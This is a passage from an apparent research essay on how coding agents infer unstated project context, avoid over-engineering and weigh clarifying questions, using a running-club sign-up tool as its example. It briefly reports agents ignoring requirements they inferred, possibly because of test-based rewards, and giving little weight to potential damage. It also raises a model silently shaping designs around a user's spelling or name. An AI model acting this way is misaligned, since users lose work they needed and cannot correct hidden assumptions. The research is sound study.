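- last winter's sign-up spreadsheet, with 9 to 26 names a week and a column headed "back?"
- deployment files for three services and a message queue, all added on the same day two years ago and never changed

The membership list and the spreadsheet both point to a light load. The deployment files suggest a much heavier one, but the club pays for only one server and its website doesn't use those files. They probably came from a tutorial or an abandoned experiment, so the agent should ignore them and tell the volunteer it is doing so.

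Inferring context can lead an agent to add a feature as well as remove one. Run leaders seem to tick people off in the spreadsheet as they return, which the request didn't mention. This matters if the phone numbers are there to help find a missing runner. A tick box takes one database column and a few lines of code, and without it the leaders might keep using the spreadsheet.

The agent would therefore build one program with a database file, a login, a field that marks organisers, a nightly backup, a tick box and a printable list. It would also give the volunteer a short list of assumptions to correct:

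- The club has about 40 members and won't grow beyond a few thousand, so the tool is one program with one database file.
- One person will look after the tool and has little time for updates, so there are no separate services.
- Only organisers, including run leaders, should see phone numbers.
- Run leaders tick people off when they return, as in last winter's spreadsheet.
- The club can manage with a printed list for a day if the server fails, so there is no second server.
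- Nobody needs the deployment files from two years ago.

The volunteer can check every line without knowing what a message queue is. The list leaves out the backup because no plausible correction would make it unnecessary.

The volunteer might still approve the list without reading it carefully, just as Lillich approved a task without understanding it. Limiting the list to assumptions that affect the design should help, because people are more likely to read a short list.

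### What Anthropic and OpenAI want models to infer

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, says Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

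Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect "background desiderata", the implicit standards that users might not mention even if asked about their goals. Their example is staying in the programming language the user is already using. Keeping sign-ups safe from a disk failure seems to be another such standard.

Claude should also consider the user's deeper goals, within limits. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out without necessarily fixing them. By the same logic, an agent could mention that a much larger club would need a database server, without building one. Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

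OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) says that a model should consider the context and the user's history as well as the wording of a request, but should never pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For longer tasks, the model should agree with the user on which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval.

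In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model lists its plans and assumptions, including non-stop flights, three nights in a hotel and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections. The list of assumptions for the club serves the same purpose. If a broader task would give much better results, the model should ask for approval before starting it. This would apply to an agent that thinks the club needs three services.

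OpenAI's default for ambiguous requests is less useful here. The model should generally assume that the user has the goals and preferences of "an average, reasonable human being". Such a person wouldn't want to lose the sign-ups, but this doesn't help the agent work out how many members the club has. If the agent pictures its average user instead, it may well picture a company programmer.

These documents describe intentions, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always live up to them.

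### How well agents recover unstated requirements

The procedure as a whole is untested, but researchers have tested the ability it depends on most, which is working out what a user's request leaves out. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) covers 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 established Python and Java projects. For each task, a model listed the details that mattered to the solution but were missing or unclear in the request, and two of the researchers checked the list. Tasks had 4.5 such details on average. In one, a user reported that a program wrongly removed spaces when it imported tab-separated files, but didn't mention that comma-separated files had to keep working as before.

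The agents, which combined three harnesses with six models, solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. A judge model traced each failure to the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. For most combinations, the main problem was a missed requirement, which accounted for 24.5–46.0% of runs. Agents were best at recovering the purpose and scope of a change. They were weaker on details such as code structure and the meaning of data, and Codex recovered only about 42% of these.

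These figures may underestimate what agents can infer. Zhou, Chong and colleagues made the lists using the developers' finished code, which the agents never saw, so some details may have been impossible to work out. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) describes a similar problem with coding benchmarks, whose tests sometimes require a particular function or file name that an agent can't infer from the task or the existing code.

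An agent may also infer a requirement and then ignore it. *TestJack* gives test-based rewards and harness instructions to make minimal changes as possible reasons. So an agent could recognize that the club needs backups and still not set them up.

The harm a mistake could do also seems to have little effect on how agents act. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 groups of tasks based on real incidents in running software. The versions of each task differed in how clear the goal was, how precisely the request identified the target and how much damage a mistake could cause. When agents acted on the wrong target, it was usually because the request described the right one vaguely. Clues about the potential damage had only a weak effect. Agents may also give too little weight to potential harm when deciding, for example, whether to add a login, although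 running commands is a different job from designing software.

Neither test varied the number of users or started from a small new project, so it is still unclear how well agents can work out a project's scale.

### Remembering earlier sessions

Earlier conversations may contain facts that aren't in the folder, but coding assistants generally don't carry them over to the next session, according to *Drawing on Memory* (2026). The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a shift towards separate memory stores that agents can search and people can inspect and control.

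*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a partner agent that builds a profile of the user. After each session, the partner records what the user wanted and preferred, and adds this to the profile. The coding agent can consult the partner in later sessions.

The test of the system used the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, rewritten as vague requests, and a model that played users with 15 profiles drawn from 453 real coding sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4, the agent solved 59.7% of the tasks with the partner and 18.1% without it. Letting the coding agent search the old sessions itself was less effective, and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. The notes seem to help because they turn old conversations into specific preferences and constraints.

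Memory can't explain the whole improvement. On a similar benchmark without earlier sessions, the partner still raised the success rate from 51.9% to 63.4%, so part of the benefit probably comes from having a second model consider what the user meant. The simulated users knew the full problem, but some would answer only one question. An agent that knew about this limit could choose its question more carefully, which is useful but isn't the same as understanding the project.

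In a three-week trial, 17 developers used the system for their own work. They accepted 74% of the partner's 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12% with changes. One useful suggestion was to keep edits minimal, a preference that could restrain an agent that tends to over-engineer. The trial had no comparison group. The suggestions were much less successful when a request was extremely vague.

The right amount of engineering depends on the project, so a profile of the user can mislead an agent. Suppose the club's volunteer works as a programmer at a bank and wants detailed access rules there. If the agent applies that preference to the club's tool, the profile will make over-engineering worse, much as human developers may rely too heavily on past projects. It would be safer to keep facts about the club in the club's own instruction file and save only general preferences, such as short explanations,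 in the profile.

Stored profiles also raise privacy concerns. Zhou, Chen and colleagues recommend getting users' consent, telling them what the system stores and letting them delete it.

### The risk of stereotyping

An agent that infers context may also stereotype the user. From the words "running club", a few spelling mistakes or a foreign name, it might conclude that the user has little money or skill and build something worse without saying so. But the volunteer could be a retired database engineer, or a sponsor might pay for the club's servers. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to be condescending about what users can understand or decide for themselves. Memory can also add bias. The profiles in *ToM-SWE* came mostly from English-speaking developers, and Zhou, Chen and colleagues warn that the system may work less well for other people.

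The best reply to the worry about stereotyping is that the right design for the club's tool depends very little on who the volunteer is. The agent can work out the load and the sensitivity of the data from the club's records. It does need to know how much time the volunteer has, but the volunteer can tell it. In an example from OpenAI, a user on ChatGPT's free plan is thinking of upgrading, but says that they mostly need quick coding hints and help with emails, and that money is tight. The model replies that the free plan may be enough, which isn't stereotyping because the user supplied the facts.

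An agent can't avoid guessing by refusing to infer anything, because building for a company by default is also a guess about who the user is. A written list of guesses at least lets the user correct them. A guess about someone's skill should never reduce protection. If the agent thinks the volunteer would struggle to manage passwords, it should simplify the login rather than remove it.

A written list doesn't prove that nothing else influenced the design, because a model might react to the spelling in a request without mentioning it. Researchers could check by keeping the club's files the same and changing only the user's name, spelling or stated job. If the agent consistently designed three services for a retired engineer and one program for a retired nurse, with the same 40 runners and the same server, it would be basing the design on the user's job rather than the project.

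## When an agent should ask instead of assuming

If the agent lists its assumptions, the volunteer can correct a wrong guess, but by then the agent has already built on that guess. Asking at the start avoids this but takes some of the volunteer's time. The agent can ask before it builds anything, build at once and state what it assumed, or ask only when the answer would change the result.

Asking first makes sense because an early mistake affects the work that follows. If the agent wrongly assumes that only one club will use the tool, every table, page and login it builds afterwards depends on that assumption. The volunteer is also easiest to reach just after sending the request.

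The case for building right away is that most people find it easier to judge a working page than to answer an abstract question. A volunteer who has never thought about waiting lists may not know what they want until they see a run fill up. If the agent guessed wrong, it can often change the page in minutes.

Asking selectively makes sense because many answers wouldn't change the design. For example, the agent doesn't need to ask for the exact number of members, because 40 and 400 lead to the same design. Asking selectively is the hardest policy to follow, because the agent has to predict what an answer would change before asking.

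### The value of a question

The choice comes down to a simple rule. An agent should ask when the expected loss that the answer would avoid is greater than the cost of the question:

p × L > c

- **p** is the chance that the agent's assumption is wrong.
- **L** is the loss if it is wrong, such as the time it takes to redo the work.
- **c** is the cost of the question, mainly the user's time.

Suppose the agent plans to build for one club, but there is a 15% chance that the volunteer wants the tool for 200 clubs. Converting it later would take 6 hours, because each club's members and organisers have to stay separate. The expected loss is:

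0.15 × 360 minutes = 54 minutes

If the volunteer needs 3 minutes to read the question and reply, the agent should ask. But if an agent could do the conversion in 10 minutes, the expected loss would be only 1.5 minutes (0.15 × 10). In that case it should state the assumption and go on. (All these numbers are guesses.)

At a 15% chance of a mistake, the question is worth asking if the rework would take more than 20 minutes (3 minutes ÷ 0.15). If the rework would take 6 hours, it is worth asking even at a 1% chance. So when a choice would take hours to redo, evidence from the club's folder, such as the invoice for one small server, may not be enough to justify skipping the question.

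The 10-minute figure covers only the code. If the volunteer has already shared the tool with other clubs, those clubs' organisers may have seen the phone numbers of people they don't know, and rewriting the program won't undo that. L should include any harm done before someone notices the mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the user knows the answer and is available to give it. If the chance of a useful reply is only 50%, the question is worth 27 minutes instead of 54. Asking this volunteer about message queues is worth almost nothing. If the volunteer has gone to bed, an agent that stops and waits loses a night, though it could avoid most of that delay by working on parts that don't depend on the answer.

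### How much questions help

Researchers often test clarifying questions by removing details from a complete task and giving them to a simulated user, a model that reveals them if the agent asks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) applies this method to the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each problem report, leaving out details such as error messages and code. Six models then worked from the full report, the short report alone, or the short report plus a simulated user they had to question.

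All six models solved more problems when they asked questions than when they didn't, but fewer than when they had the full report. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated user knew which files needed changing, which a real user might not.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) contains three vague versions of each of 750 short programming problems. One omits the goal, another omits technical conditions, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one. In one comparison, GPT-4o solved 89% of the clarified problems but only 9% of the vague ones. Vague terms did the most harm. The drop is this large partly because of the benchmark's design, since a function can hardly pass its tests if the request no longer specifies what it should return.

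*ClarEval* also measures how soon agents recover the missing conditions. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of them after an average of 1.5 conversation turns, and Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% after 2.4. GPT-5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked one, waited for the reply and then found another gap.

Counting turns favours long messages, since five questions sent together count as one turn even though the user has to answer all five. Sending questions together suits a volunteer who reads messages once a day, because five questions sent one at a time would take five days. It matters less to someone at the keyboard.

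The experiment closest to the club's situation is *SWE-Clar*, in which agents build new software for a client. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 tasks from jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, for which each client had paid at least $4,000. A model with the complete requirements played the client, and a supervisor model checked each reply before the agent saw it. The agent could ask any number of questions before building the software, but then had to build it without further contact. A task counted as a success only if every acceptance test passed.

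| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The same request, with questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested, passing 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

Some of the gain probably comes from agents learning how the tests would run the software. The hidden tests require particular inputs and outputs, and agents had instructions to ask about these. An agent that guessed a different but sensible format would fail the tests.

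Agents also stopped asking too early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully revealed only 34–54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model.

In another comparison, when agents could keep asking questions while they wrote the code, success fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their old assumptions with the client's newer answers. This is good evidence for asking early, although these were the two cheapest models in the study and stronger ones may do better.

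### Whether agents know when to ask

In the first experiment, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues forced the agents to ask. In the second, they gave each agent either the full report or the short one and let it decide whether to ask. They used a neutral prompt, which said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one, which said asking was critical to success. The table shows how often agents failed to ask about a short report and how often they asked about a full one.

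| Model | Failed to ask, neutral prompt | Asked needlessly, neutral prompt | Failed to ask, strong prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. With the strong prompt, Llama asked about nearly everything and Qwen never asked. These models are now old, but the results show that adding "ask me if anything is unclear" to a request may not produce good questions.

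The two Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first and then asked around four questions. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, immediately asked around six, some of which it could have answered by reading the code. The Claude models got about as much information with fewer questions.

### Testing whether the answer matters

*CONTRA* puts the third policy into practice by checking what each answer would change. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed it for short programs, and it needs no extra training. It has four steps:

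1. **Collect questions.** A model writes as many questions about the request as it can, each with two plausible answers. It keeps going until two rounds in a row produce nothing new, or until it reaches a limit.
2. **Remove the obvious ones.** The model drops questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour. It also drops those that the request already answers, and has to cite the text that answers them.
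3. **Try both answers.** For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second. It runs all six on the same inputs, at least seven of them. A result counts only if two of the three programs for an answer agree, so that a bug in one program doesn't look like a real difference. The question survives if the two answers lead to different results on at least one input.
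4. **Ask one at a time.** After each reply, the model checks which questions still matter. It stops when none do or when it has asked five.

Suppose one question is what should happen if a runner signs up twice for the same run. The answer could be to ignore the second sign-up or to reserve a place for a guest. When given the same name twice, the first three programs count one runner and the other three count two, so the agent should ask. If the question is whether to store the names in a list or a table, all six programs give the same result, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

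Fang and colleagues tested *CONTRA* on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, comparing its questions with a reference list of questions worth asking. Averaged over four models, it asked 38% of the questions on the list, and 45% of the questions it asked were on the list. Of the three other methods, the one with the highest combined score reached 24% and 33%.

Better questions hardly improved the code. GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% of the incomplete tasks with *CONTRA* and 62.5% with a plain prompt, even though it asked only 15% of the reference questions with the plain prompt. The model may have guessed many of the missing details correctly, in which case some of the reference questions weren't worth a user's time.

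The third step has a more serious problem when the method is used to prevent over-engineering. It compares what programs do, but the number of users mainly affects how they have to run. If the question is whether the club has 40 members or 400,000, all six programs could return the same list of names in a small test, and the method would discard the question. A version for new projects would also have to compare the designs under heavy load and estimate their monthly upkeep.

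Fang and colleagues also made a Claude Code plugin that supports the second policy, which is to build first and state assumptions. After the agent finishes, the plugin reviews the changes and lists the decisions that the request left open, ranked partly by how easy they are to reverse.

In 40 small tasks from real projects, the plugin listed 262 decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own account. To object to a decision, a user needs to know what the request left open, what the agent chose and what else it could have done. Without the plugin, Claude Code gave all three for only 3% of the decisions it reported. With the plugin, the share was 46%. An agent that builds before asking therefore needs to do more than write its usual summary.

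### Questions that users can answer

A question can matter and still be useless if the user doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI with this in mind. They rewarded it for asking questions that were specific to the problem, that the user could answer, and that sought information missing from the report and likely to affect success. They treated a question as answerable if the original, complete report contained the answer.

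CLARITI then asked questions on behalf of a coding agent for 250 shortened problem reports:

| Source of questions | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| CLARITI, trained without the reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| None, but with the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking about 40% fewer questions. Without the reward for answerable questions, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. The researchers think useless exchanges clutter the agent's prompt and make its work worse. Only 37% of even the fully trained model's questions were answerable, so it still often asked about things the user didn't know.

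Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, such as their Python version. Unanswerable ones asked for the best version or a description of the whole architecture.

### Training an agent to weigh a question

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, train a model to estimate the value of a question directly. Their definition is close to the rule above:

value of asking = expected result after asking − expected result of proceeding

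When an agent compares asking a question now with proceeding, it should count anything it would later find out or ask if it proceeded. If the agent is going to read the membership list anyway, asking the user for the number of members adds nothing.

An informative question has no value if the answer doesn't help the agent decide what to do. In an example from *CLEAT*, an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. The agent would learn something about the user by asking which airline they prefer, but that wouldn't help it choose, so it's better to ask when they have to arrive.

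To measure a question's value, the researchers continue an unfinished conversation several times with the question and several times without it, keeping the simulated user's hidden goal the same. They use the difference between the average results to train a small second model to predict the value of similar questions. They also use these results to train the agent to make better use of the answers. When the system is in use, the agent asks a question only if the second model predicts a gain.

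With a small model, Qwen3-4B, *CLEAT* had the highest average score in all ten test settings. In travel planning, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. Training that favoured informative questions instead of valuable ones did worse in all six settings where the researchers compared the two.

None of the ten settings involved writing software, so it is unclear whether a coding agent could learn to predict the value of a question about project context. The method accounts for the user's time only if the test penalizes long conversations. Otherwise, under the method, a question is worth asking even if it improves the expected result only slightly.

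### How far the experiments apply

These experiments support asking about missing details, but they reveal little about over-engineering because the missing information in the coding benchmarks mostly concerns what the program should do. In *Asking What Matters*, for example, the six kinds of missing information are errors, expected behaviour, implementation details, outside references, steps to reproduce a fault, and software versions. None covers the number of users, the budget or who will maintain the software.

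The scores also don't penalize over-engineering. An agent in *SWE-Clar* could ask excellent questions, build three services and a message queue that the user doesn't need, and still pass every test.

The simulated users are also unusually helpful. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) instructs its simulated user not to contradict anything it said earlier, whereas a real volunteer might say on Monday that only organisers need phone numbers and on Thursday that everyone does. A separate model compares the conversation with the full specification and tells the simulated user which gap to explain next.

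Even with the complete requirements to refer to, the simulated client in *SWE-Clar* got about 300 of its 4,418 first replies wrong. The supervisor model caught most of these errors before the agent saw them, but the club has no supervisor to check the volunteer's replies.

A better test would use a simulated volunteer who knows how many members the club has but not what a message queue is, and who takes hours to reply and sometimes doesn't reply. The score would combine the time the volunteer spends answering questions with the time it takes to fix and maintain the finished tool.

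### What real users put up with

The rule depends on how much of the user's time a question takes, and there is little evidence on that. Three minutes covers reading and replying, but an interruption can also break the user's concentration.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2% of turns, and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The data can't show how users felt about being asked, or whether more questions would have prevented many of these complaints, some of which were surely about bugs.

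Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that some of these questions may be unnecessary. Baumann and colleagues note that they found a much lower rate of clarifying questions, but the developers they studied were early adopters working on public projects and may not be typical.

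Anthropic also found that users interrupted Claude most often, in 32% of cases, to provide missing technical context or corrections. A question at the start might have prevented some of these interruptions. But in 17% of cases, users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and extra questions could make them wait longer.

Two small studies asked people for their opinions:

- Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, found that raters preferred the final answers of an assistant that asked questions first in about 80% of cases. But the assistant used a very small model, and a model wrote the vague requests for the study. When the raters compared the quality of the questions, they read prepared examples, so nobody was interrupting their own work.
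- *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed developers for five days while an AI system made suggestions unprompted. The 15 who completed the study differed widely in how active they wanted it to be. A suggestion is easier to ignore than a question, so they might have been less patient with questions.

When a mistake would waste a lot of time, the exact amount of time lost to an interruption hardly matters. The question about the 200 clubs is worth 54 minutes, so the agent should ask it even if the volunteer loses half an hour to the interruption. The length of the interruption matters much more for small questions, especially when there are many of them. Twenty questions at three minutes each take an hour, which may be longer than the agent needs to build the whole tool.

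### What to ask the volunteer early

The questions most worth asking early concern choices that are expensive or impossible to reverse. For the club, these might be:

| Question | What depends on the answer | What a wrong guess could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Will any other clubs use the tool? | Whether to keep each club's data separate | Strangers see phone numbers, and someone has to separate live data |
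| Who should be able to see phone numbers? | What each member can see after logging in | Nobody can take back a number that someone has copied |
| Will leaders use the list to find a missing runner? | Whether they need a copy that works without a signal | The list isn't there in an emergency |
| Will the club need records of past runs? | What the tool saves from the first day | The club can't recover what the tool never saved |

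The agent should check the folder before asking, since last winter's spreadsheet may answer the third question. It can guess the page's colours and the wording of reminders, because both are easy to correct.

Agents can write and change code quickly, so fewer questions are worth asking. These four still are, because the main consequences of a wrong assumption fall outside the code. Some choices also get harder to reverse over time. For example, splitting the data by club takes minutes while the database is empty, but much longer once 200 clubs are using it.

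The agent can put all four questions in one message and attach its best guess to each, for example "I'm assuming that only your club will use this. Is that right?" If the guesses are correct, the volunteer can reply in one word. If the volunteer doesn't reply, the agent can keep working with its guesses and made-up names, but wait for an answer before it loads the real phone numbers or puts the tool online.
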